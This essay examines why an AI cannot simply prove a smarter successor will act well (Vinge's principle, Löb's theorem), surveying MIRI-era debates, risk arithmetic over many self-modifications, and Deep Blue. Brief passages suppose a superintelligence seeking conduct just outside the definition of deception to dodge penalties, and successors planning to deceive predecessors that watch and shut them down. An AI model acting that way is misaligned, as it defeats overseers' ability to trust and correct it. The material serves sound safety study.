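# Human trust in more capable agents as a model for trusting a smarter successor

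## Why a smarter agent must be judged without predicting its actions

People regularly leave decisions to someone more capable. A patient lets a surgeon operate, and a retiring owner hands the firm to a manager who understands the market better. The person relying on someone else (the trustor) usually cannot predict what the more capable person (the trustee) will do. If the trustor could, they would have much less reason to hand over the decision.

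Researchers in artificial intelligence study an extreme version of this situation. They call anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals an agent. A capable enough program could build another agent or rewrite its own code, and the resulting successor might be far more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats this as a problem of delegation, in which the first agent decides exactly what the successor looks like and wants it to keep serving the first agent's goals in situations the first agent cannot understand. An agent that keeps learning until it is much smarter has the same problem with its later self. Demski and Garrabrant give royal succession as a human example.

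An agent endorses a successor when it chooses, based on its own goals and beliefs, to let the successor act without altering or overruling it. A theorem of mathematical logic rules out the most natural proofs that a successor will do well, which a careful designer might otherwise have the agent demand. People endorse surgeons and managers on other grounds, without any proof. It is an open question whether those grounds would also serve an agent choosing a smarter successor, and the answer depends on exactly why such proofs fail.

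### Sure of the outcome, unsure of the moves

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the online AI safety reference Arbital, opens with a recollection by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected an early attempt, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. An author would have to be a genius too to work out what such a character would do next.

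If you could predict the move that a much stronger chess program would make in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good as the program. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, you cannot predict its move in every position. This is Vinge's principle, and it implies that anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

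Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. At noughts and crosses, a child can learn the best move in every position, so nobody can be unpredictably good. One reader of that page objected that a person could discover every move of a chess program by running it with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle therefore concerns what an agent can work out by its own methods in the time it has. It applies to an agent deciding whether to build a successor, since simulating the successor in full would come close to building it.

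Someone about to play a game against a far stronger program is unsure of its next move but fairly sure of losing. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. A thought experiment on the Arbital page compares the program with a second player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to the program's possible moves in each position. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to the program and beat the random player. A surprising move from the program suggests that you missed something good on the board, while one from the random player is probably a blunder. Your confidence about the result must therefore come from a belief about how the program selects its moves, rather than from your forecasts of single moves.

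Vingean reflection is reasoning in abstract terms about a more capable agent, including one's own later self, without predicting its actions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, points out that even deciding to think for another minute involves such reasoning. A chess player would not take the extra minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it cannot know those thoughts beforehand, or it would not need the minute. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of driving to a new city, where you plan the route beforehand but not your individual steps, and trust your later self with the rest.

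The standard theory of rational choice is poorly suited to judging an agent without predicting its actions. Backward induction plans from the last decision back to the first, so it evaluates a future agent by computing what that agent will do. The more general rule, maximizing expected utility (choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability), normally assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For such a reasoner, as *Embedded Agency* explains, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing which policy that self will follow. *New report*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a 2015 paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives this problem as the reason for turning to agents that use formal proofs. A proof can establish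 something about every action a successor might take without listing the actions.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that even extensive testing, backed by a gut feeling that the good behavior will continue, is not enough to vet a successor when a mistake could be catastrophic. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A smarter search would find stranger solutions. Engineers who want very high reliability in software such as autopilots often use formal logic, and Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent might need something similar before it replaces itself.

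A proof-based agent is the extreme case of this, because it acts only when it can prove, in a fixed formal system, that the action meets its goal. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every step. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can state nearly all of their work. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) used proof-based agents to model self-modification. They wanted each agent to approve building another agent very similar to itself, including in its goals, so that the design would repeat like tiles across a floor. Tiling therefore means that a property persists because each agent is willing to pass it on.

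*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple version. The agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing, on the assumption that this is unlikely to destroy the world. It also has a suggester, a clever component that it does not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, but it must attach a formal proof, in a system $T$, that the proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

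An outside observer can easily endorse this agent, because it always either takes the default action or has a proof in $T$ that its choice is at least as good. If the theorems of $T$ are true, the agent never does worse than the default. The observer can reach this conclusion without considering any particular action, so the reasoning is consistent with Vinge's principle.

Now let the proposed action be the installation of a successor with the same design, using the same system $T$. Suppose the agent has already proved that the installation will work and that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. It still has to show that the successor will not do worse than that default. Write $\varphi(a)$ for "action $a$ is at least as good as the successor's default", and $\Box\varphi(a)$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi(a)$ in $T$". By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove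 that whatever action $a$ the successor takes, either $a$ is the default or $\Box\varphi(a)$ holds. The default is no worse than itself. For every other action the agent needs to get from "the successor proved it" to "it is true", and since it does not know which action the successor will choose, it needs this for all of them:

$$T \vdash \forall a\,\bigl(\Box\varphi(a) \to \varphi(a)\bigr)$$

(The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves".) This is the step that the outside observer took without a thought.

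### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules the step out. It applies to any system $T$ strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $S$ is provable in $T$, then $S$ is true" only for sentences $S$ that it can already prove. If $T$ could prove this for every sentence, including those nobody has settled yet, it could also prove every sentence, true or false.

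For any sentence $\varphi$, Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$", written $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$. Within $T$, if $L is provable, then it is also provable that $L$ is provable, and the two proofs together yield a proof of $\varphi$. So $T$ proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$. With the trusting assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, $T$ also proves $\Box L \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$. Since $T$ can verify its own finished proofs, it also proves $\Box L$, and $\varphi$ follows.

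If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the trusting assumption amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. In the case of the successor, Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent that assumed the missing step would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. It would therefore conclude, without any evidence, that the default is the worst possible policy.

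The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot prove that whatever its own formal system proves is true, and so cannot approve a successor that uses the same system. The obstacle arises only when Löb's theorem and Vinge's principle are combined. If the successor supplied a proof of $\varphi(a)$ for one particular action, the parent could check the proof and accept its conclusion despite Löb's theorem. But the parent cannot accept in advance the conclusions of proofs it has not seen, and to see them in advance it would have to know what the successor is going to do.

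The obstacle would remain even if the agent's model of its environment were perfect, because a successor's source code is a mathematical object and the step that fails concerns what follows when that code has checked a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the whole approach on the grounds that proofs about the real world rest on assumed probabilities, for instance about how observations relate to one another, and so are no more reliable than statistical calculation. That seems right, and Fallenstein and Soares themselves call formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but the failing step doesn't depend on such proofs. The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. Löb's argument needs a self-referential sentence and a few rules about what is provable, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge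 and belief face the same obstacle, then proposes two logics that avoid it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results for probabilistic ways to avoid it.

### Weaker and weaker successors

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC. Let $T_1$ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can carry out the whole argument for a successor that reasons in $T_6$, because the step from "$T_6$ proves X" to "X" is an axiom of $T_7$. The $T_6$ agent can approve a $T_5$ agent in turn, but after seven rewrites the successor reasons in $T_0$ and can no longer use the argument. Starting at $T_{1000}$ allows a thousand rewrites. This method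 also requires each successor to be able to prove less than its parent, even though the successor is meant to be smarter.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a better construction, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove the next sound for a restricted class of statements, so the rewriting never has to stop. These statements have roughly the form "for every time $t$, such-and-such holds up to $t$", where a computer can check each instance. "Up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world" qualifies. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a 2015 MIRI workshop, criticizes constructions of this kind because the agent must change itself at every step and still cannot trust an exact copy of itself.

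The same summary illustrates the obstacle with an agent that is short of memory. The agent proves a difficult result and writes it down in a notebook. When the question comes up again a week later, the agent finds the note and can infer that it must have proved the result, and hence that the result is provable. Under most of the designs then being considered, it could not go on to conclude that the result is true, so it could not use its own notes.

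### The thesis advisor's theorem

People often use notes, their own and other people's. Benja Fallenstein's parable about this, *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, begins with a case of ordinary trust and then departs from it.

Suppose a young mathematician tells you that a problem follows easily from a surprising theorem, and when you ask for the proof, she says she has the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor reasons by exactly the same rules as she does and states a theorem only after checking the proof beyond doubt. Her reliance on the advisor is normal, since working mathematicians use results whose proofs they have never read and readily move from "she proved it" to "it is true". A proof-based agent cannot make that step. Fallenstein imagines an agent that reasons in PA, establishes that an automated theorem prover also uses PA, and sees that the prover has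 produced a useful lemma. The agent can prove that a proof of the lemma exists, but it cannot use the lemma.

Then you ask the young mathematician whether she knows her advisor's proof. She says yes, and explains that the advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on without end. In this story, human history stretches back forever. Everyone in the line checked that the person before them was reliable, but nobody ever proved the theorem, and she doesn't understand why that bothers you.

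So the agent has a reason to be stubborn. If each reasoner may accept whatever an equally good reasoner accepts, a chain of reasoners can satisfy the rule without any of them having done the actual work. Fallenstein concludes that any satisfactory way past the obstacle must leave only finitely many links between you and someone who did that work. The descending systems $T_7, T_6, \dots$ guarantee this because they run out. Nik Weaver suggested a simpler method, which lets the agent act if it has proved an action safe, or proved that this is provable, or proved that *that* is provable, to any depth. If a theorem prover displays a lemma with its depth, say 1584, a second prover relying on that display must show at least 1585, so the numbers fall as you trace the lemma back to its source. The agent can use a display that includes the number. It still cannot use one without the number, and the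 workshop summary concludes that the proposal does not solve the original problem of approving a successor.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. If the agent trusts its later self, it reasons that the later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way, waiting seems safe, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited to ZFC escapes the paradox because it cannot trust its later self, so it presses the button at once. *Embedded Agency* describes a good theory of trust as walking a narrow line between trusting too little and trusting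 too much.

Readers of the parable thought that people already manage this. One commented that in real life every link in a chain of testimony carries some chance of error, so confidence falls as the chain grows, until somebody who badly needs the result checks it. Mathematicians do seem to behave this way. Someone replied that a real reasoner would indeed have to use probabilities, but that nobody yet properly understood probabilistic reasoning about logical statements. The commenter also assumed that the people in the chain are usually right and would admit it if they had not checked.

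### Competence, goals and reliance

Those assumptions concern both ability and intent. To use her advisor's theorem, the student has to believe that the advisor can tell a valid proof from a faulty one and is trying to tell her the truth. Arbital makes the same distinction for the builders of a chess program, who can be confident that it is trying to win and, separately, that it reasons effectively about how to win.

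Trusting an agent's competence means believing that it is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, while trusting its goals means believing that they are close enough to what the trustor wants. A chess player facing a grandmaster fully trusts the grandmaster's competence but knows that the grandmaster's goal is to beat him. When an agent has the wrong goal, more competence makes things worse. People can recognize competence even without knowing the goal. Arbital suggests that explorers who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that an intelligent designer had wanted to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

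The proof-based agent can easily check its successor's goals, because its designers wrote the goal down exactly and the agent can read in the successor's code which statements the successor must prove before acting. The Löbian obstacle concerns only competence, specifically whether the agent can believe the successor's proofs. People have a harder time checking goals, because few could write down their own in a form that a machine could check. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that cannot spell out what it wants will find it hard to guarantee that a successor wants the same.

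Merely relying on an agent requires less than trusting it. It means acting on the expectation that the agent will behave in a certain way, whatever its reasons. A detective who sets a trap relies on the smuggler's greed without trusting the smuggler. This kind of reliance works only as long as the agent's behavior can be predicted. A much smarter agent will meet situations and find options that those depending on it never considered. In those cases, they need some reason to think that the agent's aims will still lead it to act well.

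When people have no proof, they may judge the trustee by its track record, meaning past performance that someone can score and use to predict future performance. A track record is mainly evidence of competence, and that evidence weakens as new tasks become less like the old ones.

A trustor may also consider incentives, the rewards and penalties that give the trustee a reason to serve the trustor. Incentives can work on a trustee who does not care about the trustor, provided that someone can recognize bad service when it happens. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a superintelligent agent facing penalties for deception would look for conduct that falls just outside the definition of deception.

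Trustors may also rely on shared goals, an overlap between what the trustee wants for its own sake and what the trustor wants. Shared goals would support trust even where nobody can check, but they are the hardest of these grounds for trust to observe, because a trustee with quite different goals may behave the same way as long as it expects someone to be looking.

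## The dispute over whether human reasoning already shows the answer

A retiring owner who hands the firm to a manager does not first prove that the manager's reasoning is sound, and people rely on their own later judgment just as casually. When MIRI published its work on the Löbian obstacle in 2013, several readers concluded that the obstacle was nothing much to worry about. Their argument goes roughly like this:

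1. People predict and trust themselves and each other without formal proofs.
2. They do so fairly reliably.
3. Nothing suggests that artificial agents would have to be different.
4. So the Löbian obstacle will not matter in practice.

All sides accepted that people manage without proofs, but they disagreed about how reliable people are and whether someone building an AI can learn anything useful from their example.

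### Steinhardt and Sinick

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, made the argument in a comment on Luke Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013). Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, had written that its researchers kept finding easy results that others had overlooked. Steinhardt thought the researchers had failed to think concretely enough about their problem. People seem perfectly able to predict their own future behavior despite Löb's theorem, he wrote, and he had yet to see an argument for why AIs should be different. He gave a similar case from computer science, where no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but engineers regularly prove useful facts about particular programs.

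Jonah Sinick had raised similar doubts a few months earlier, in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post in which Yudkowsky presented the tiling paper. Sinick wrote that people constantly make small changes to themselves without their goals drifting very far, especially if they are determined to keep them. He also compared a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, which has become steadily better at its "goal" of raising GDP even as it keeps changing. That comparison is loose, since an economy doesn't choose its own redesigns. His stronger complaint was that people might build AI in any of a vast number of ways (he suggested ten billion as an example), so research on one formal model would probably be irrelevant.

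Another participant in these discussions argued more cautiously that because natural and cultural evolution produced agents that get past the obstacle, the ordinary development of AI will probably produce them too, perhaps by another route. On this view, somebody may still have to solve the problem, but nobody needs to make a special effort to solve it ahead of time.

### A working example without a design

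Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling paper at MIRI's workshops, thought Steinhardt was missing the point, because no existing formal framework could capture reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason this way and do it well, their example shows that a solution exists, but nobody yet understands what it is.

Christiano compared the skeptics to someone who tells an early logician that people already reason without formal rules, which would have been true but a poor reason not to develop logic. He illustrated what was missing with an agent that is offered $10 to destroy itself. The agent should normally refuse, because it can achieve more by carrying on, but if it cannot trust its own later decisions, it has no clear reason to expect that. Christiano agreed that real agents would probably not use logic in such a naive way.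 He thought that replacing proofs with probabilities softened the impossibility results, but that nobody had yet shown how an agent of that kind would work.

Steinhardt answered that human reasoning seems to come nowhere near the difficulties that Gödel and Löb discovered, which makes them a strange place to start. He said he had not meant to dismiss a problem just because people can solve it. This is a complaint about research priorities, and MIRI's position was closer to his than the argument might suggest. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussions that he was not predicting the obstacle would block AI, and that nobody needed to solve it to build an intelligent machine. He wanted a precise problem to work on. He argued that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is too confused about chess to build a player with limited power. He thought the same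 probably held for building an agent that modifies itself without losing its goals.

The example from computer science fared worse. Steinhardt sketched an agent that considers replacing its own procedure for choosing actions. It could restrict itself to replacements that are easy to analyze, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking every possible transition between them. Alternatively, it could require a proof of safety for every replacement. The agent would then miss out on safe replacements that have no such proof, but Steinhardt did not find this very restrictive.

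Benja Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this second design, and that its problem lies in how the agent can trust a successor, not in the safe replacements it misses. Steinhardt trusts his agent because it accepts only changes it has proved safe, but Löb's theorem keeps the agent from trusting a successor on the same grounds. This matters once successors build their own successors. The 999,999th program will design the millionth using principles the first could not follow, so nobody can analyze the millionth in advance. The only hope is to reason in general terms that each program builds only safe programs, and the first program must be able to reason that way too. An engineer's tool that proves a loop will end because a counter falls on each pass does not reason in this general way.

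MIRI had in mind a line of successors arising in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Fallenstein's reply rules out the engineers' example, because engineers are not proving that a program will reason well about programs it has yet to invent. The reply does not rule out the human example, since people do form views about the judgment of their successors' successors without proofs. How much weight the human example deserves depends on how often those views are right.

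### A billion changes in a row

Yudkowsky's reply to Sinick was that human beings do not make billions of self-modifications one after another, so they are no proof that human-quality reasoning is good enough for that. His worry was about small risks that add up. Suppose that each change has a probability $p$ of ruining the agent's goals, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ changes all go well is

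$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A 99% chance of making a billion changes without a mistake requires $p$ to be no more than about one in 100 billion, a figure Fallenstein gave in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). People are nowhere near that reliable about anything difficult. Someone who made one mistake per thousand such decisions would have about one chance in 22,000 of making ten thousand of them without a mistake.

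In the interview, Muehlhauser imagined a John Doe who does not reason by formal logic but feels that he could make many changes to himself and keep his goals, given enough computing power and plenty of time to think about each change. If John is right, there must be methods other than logic that make the risk of losing his goals very small. Fallenstein thought John was probably wrong. The changes people can make to themselves today do not alter the brain's design, and they are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. A self-improving AI would probably change itself much more than that. If John did manage a long series of such changes, Fallenstein expected he would do it by proving theorems and having a computer check the proofs.

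Muehlhauser agreed and used himself as an example. His move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept using the same algorithm to learn from rewards. Fallenstein added that people switch between being environmentalists and opposing environmentalism, but they do not become "triangularists", who feel a moral duty to make every everyday tool triangular. Changing a mind's basic architecture could produce goals as odd as that. So Sinick's observation that people's goals drift only slowly may be accurate but weak evidence about an agent that rewrites itself, because people have never tried anything comparable.

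Fallenstein also asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's whole brain that starts modifying itself to become superintelligent while trying to preserve its values. It considers billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realized how confident it needed to be about each change and refused to make most of them. Fallenstein knew of no way for it to become confident enough except through formally verified proofs.

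Steinhardt did not think that this captured their disagreement. He wanted concrete examples of the obstacle getting in the way, and everything he could think of from his own work in AI and verification suggested that it didn't. Fallenstein conceded that the only examples available were toy models, because nobody could yet describe a real self-rewriting AI.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano also challenged the number of changes, arguing that people should talk about tens and not billions. A change that makes an AI 30% better at designing AI is fairly modest for a major software update, but ten in a row make it more than 13 times better, and by then the original work is obsolete. Thirty make it about 2,600 times better. An AI that finds many small improvements could install them in batches, which he estimated would slow it down by less than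 a quarter.

| Changes | Independent risk per change | Chance that all go well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

With thirty changes, the requirement falls from a level no human judgment could meet to one that very careful people might. But a 1% risk per change still leaves about a one-in-four chance of disaster, and a risk as low as one in 3,000 is hard to verify, because 95% confidence would require observing about 9,000 comparable changes without a failure.

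Christiano's essay partly persuaded Fallenstein, who accepted in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014) that an AI could probably make ten or twenty large improvements safely if it began with the right goals, reasoned as well as people do and had a clean design that its builders understood. Each version would stay in place after building the next one and watch it for mistakes in reasoning and thoughts about deceiving its predecessor. If it found any, it could shut the new version down and fix the problem. Fallenstein still did not think this would be reliable enough for a whole intelligence explosion, so the AI produced by those first steps would have to invent a better method for the rest.

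This moved most of the disagreement to whether anyone could be justifiably confident that the first AI in the series had the right goals and would go on reasoning well about problems that nobody had tested it on. A skeptic could answer that people have the same problem and cope. Evolution did not select humans for skill at mathematical philosophy, so that skill must be a by-product of general intelligence, and an AI with general intelligence should have it too. Fallenstein doubted this because natural selection is still much better than human engineers at making things robust. For example, wild animals live in cities, and trees survive holes in their trunks. People's ability to cope with strange new problems may come from that history and not from intelligence as such. Fallenstein offered this only as a possibility, but it directly answers the claim that nothing suggests artificial agents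 would be different.

### Failures that come together

The figures in the table assume that each change carries an independent risk of failure. Steinhardt did not accept this, and his first choice of model was a martingale, a random process in which steps towards failure are balanced, on average, by steps away from it. Such a process can have a low risk of failure over an extremely long run, even though chance affects every step.

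Fallenstein worked out what this might mean for an AI. Give the AI a quality score $X_t$ between 0 and 1 after $t$ changes, where 0 stands for a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose that, given everything known at the time, no change lowers the expected score:

$$E[X_{t+1} \mid \text{information at } t] \ge X_t$$

Because the score is never above 1, its expected value cannot be larger than the probability that it is above 0. After any number of changes $n$, therefore,

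$$P(X_n > 0) \ge E[X_n] \ge X_0$$

An AI that starts with a score of 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether it makes thirty changes or a billion. (Strictly speaking, this is a submartingale. Steinhardt pointed out that it becomes a supermartingale if 1 stands for failure.)

The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the first change carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. To keep the expected score at 0.99, the AI must reach a score of 1 if the change goes well. After that it can take no further risk, because the score can't rise any higher to offset a possible fall. Sinick made a related point with risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, which add up to less than 2% however long the series continues. Another reader asked what would make the risks fall so quickly.

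Under Steinhardt's answer, the agent no longer needs to keep the risk of every change below one in 100 billion. It can take a larger risk early on if it expects to learn something that makes later changes safer, and Steinhardt suggested building this trade-off into the agent's rule for acting. But over a billion changes, the risk of each change, given that all the earlier ones went well, still has to average about one in 100 billion, however the failures are related. Fallenstein thought the martingale was mostly a new description of the problem. Yudkowsky couldn't see where the initial statistical guarantees would come from. Tests can supply them if future cases resemble the test cases, but an agent that becomes much more capable keeps encountering new kinds of cases.

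Failures can also be related because they share a cause. Christiano observed that an ordinary software update contains many small features, and that its chance of failing can't be calculated as if each feature were an independent risk. An agent with a sound way of judging changes may be well served by it every time, but a hidden flaw in that method may endanger all the changes together. Formal proof is the extreme case because, as Yudkowsky's post explains, if the axioms are true, then so is everything that follows from them, and the billionth proof adds no new risk. A martingale argument would thus serve the same purpose as a formal proof, which is to keep risk from adding up across changes. Steinhardt was right that logic need not be the only way to do this, but he did not have another one ready.

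People seem to get their confidence in their own reasoning from experience. According to Christiano's essay, they have no axiom that their reasoning is sound, and trust themselves only as far as they have found themselves to be trustworthy. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats those of wise colleagues, as evidence that can always be outweighed by new evidence. An agent as good as we are at estimating things would then estimate the value of a successor as it estimates anything else. This would make it as good as people are at judging successors, but it would not make people good at judging successors far more capable than anyone they have dealt with.

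### Simply believing that one's logic is sound

Some years later, Morgan Rogers suggested that the obstacle disappears once we stop asking the agent to prove its own soundness. No reasoner can justify its way of reasoning without already relying on it. A chess program that doesn't know about castling may follow its rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game, and it can't discover this from the rules alone. People reason anyway, because they believe that their logic fits the world. Rogers proposed that an agent should hold the same belief, outside its formal system, and revise it if experience shows that it is wrong. The agent would then expect the conclusion of a proof from any source to be true, just as it does with its own proofs.

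Abram Demski objected that an agent that adopts the belief that its logic $L$ is sound then reasons in a stronger logic, $L'$. It can trust agents that reason in $L$, but not agents that reason in $L'$, including itself. Nor can it adopt a belief that $L$ and that same belief are sound together, because by Löb's theorem this would normally make the system inconsistent. The agent can therefore still only trust a successor whose logic is weaker than its own, and that successor faces the same limit.

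Rogers answered that the second agent's other beliefs make no difference. If the first agent accepts only proofs in $L$, it can use the second agent to find them, even if the second agent holds inconsistent beliefs, as long as its proofs in $L$ are valid. This would be useful, just as a mathematician can safely use a brilliant but eccentric colleague by checking every proof. But it falls short of endorsing a successor, because a successor has to decide for itself what to do when nobody is checking. Demski kept asking how Rogers's agent would act differently from the one in the tiling paper, and he never got a design that would let the agent trust an equal.

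Demski distinguished what an agent relies on when it acts from what it would endorse if asked. People may well rely on the soundness of their own reasoning without being able to state or defend the principle involved, much as they can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how it stays up. Rogers's description fits people quite well, but it is less useful to someone who has to write the principle into a program.

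### What reviewers thought in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, was deciding whether to fund MIRI and asked twelve anonymous reviewers, eight from outside and four of its own technical advisers, to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. One paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with the obstacle in working software. The software used HOL, a logic in which computers check proofs, and could reason about proofs about proofs. The wider the range of infinite sets the user was willing to assume exist, the more levels of this reasoning it could support.

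In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), two of the organization's own advisers doubted that the obstacle matters. The first agreed with Christiano, and thought the obstacle would probably not trouble an agent that used probabilities and judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. But this adviser added that anyone who considered the question settled had probably not engaged seriously with the other side. The second adviser expected AIs to reason mostly by rules of thumb and doubted that "we live in a world where this is an issue". If it did become one, this adviser thought there might be easier solutions, such as allowing a fixed number of successors or letting an AI improve only some of its parts. The second adviser still found the paper the most impressive of MIRI's work.

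The paper's one outside reviewer was more enthusiastic and called it an important milestone towards analyzing systems that have some understanding of themselves. As far as this reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower of reasoning in a general-purpose proof system before, and only about twenty people had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any program that updates itself. It might fail at a realistic scale in ways that are hard to predict.

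Responding for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of what the first adviser had written, including the prediction that sound probabilistic reasoning would not run into the same trouble. He gave the human example as a reason, since people "manage to more-or-less trust themselves most of the time", and said MIRI aimed to turn intuitions like this into mathematics. He disagreed with the second adviser about rules of thumb, arguing that if they approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work very well either. MIRI had tried letting an AI improve only its parts and found that it did not help.

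By then, the two sides agreed on much of what Steinhardt had argued. Neither expected practical AIs to be theorem provers that get stuck on Löb's theorem. Soares thought they still disagreed about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI serve human interests if nobody understood the principles behind its reasoning. The human example cannot settle that disagreement, because people do not understand the principles behind their own reasoning either, and have never had to rely on a mind much more capable than any human one.

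### Cheaper proofs

One practical reason for preferring human-style trust was that proofs took too much work. In the 2013 interview, Muehlhauser remarked that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, did not scale well at all. It needed too much computing, and people had to spend too many hours writing a correct specification. Fallenstein expected future AIs to cope, because they would be smarter than people and would not tire of long chains of boring lemmas.

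That expectation is starting to come true. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, so formal verification takes far less work than it did in 2013. An AI could plausibly attach proofs to many of the changes it proposes.

Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the obstacle, which concerns proofs that a successor has yet to find. It also does not resolve the second half of Muehlhauser's complaint. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to crash with a memory error, but nobody knows how to specify as exactly what it means for a successor to still want what its builder wanted.

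## Chess and Go programs that play better than their makers

The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so the makers of a chess program can be sure they have told it to aim for what they want. They only have to judge how well it plays, and since the 1990s they have been judging programs that easily beat them.

### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match in 1997. To choose a move, it examined its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula that rewarded things like extra pieces and a safe king. Then it worked backwards, assuming each side would pick whatever was best for itself. If one move let the opponent choose between positions worth +2 and −3 to Deep Blue, and another offered a choice between +1 and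 0, the opponent would choose −3 after the first move and 0 after the second, so Deep Blue would play the second.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom chips that did much of Deep Blue's search. The machine examined about 200 million positions per second on average. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also credit its complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games, and search extensions, which follow some lines of play further than others.

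These programmers knew the goal, the search procedure and the evaluation function in detail, but they did not know what Deep Blue would play. In three minutes, a normal time for a tournament move, it could examine 36 billion positions. A person checking one position per second would need more than 1,100 years to do the same.

As Yudkowsky points out, Deep Blue's makers still knew enough to have good reason to expect it to play for a win and play well. A program that scores positions sensibly and always heads for the best score it can force will tend to reach good positions, even if no one can predict which ones.

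The argument is much better evidence of Deep Blue's goal than of its strength. An earlier version had the same goal and general method, and the programmers were just as right about that goal in 1996, when it lost its first match against Kasparov by four points to two. One of Hsu's original aims for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a chess machine in the class of Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, ran about a thousand times faster, and he had to build it to find out.

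The designers also knew that computers made characteristic mistakes, and they wanted a machine with very few weaknesses, all of them hard for an opponent to exploit. They gave the evaluation function a term for every computer weakness they knew of, and left a way to add hardware for any that turned up later. This is about as much as a designer can do by understanding a program, and it deals only with weaknesses that somebody has noticed.

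### Trusting the results instead

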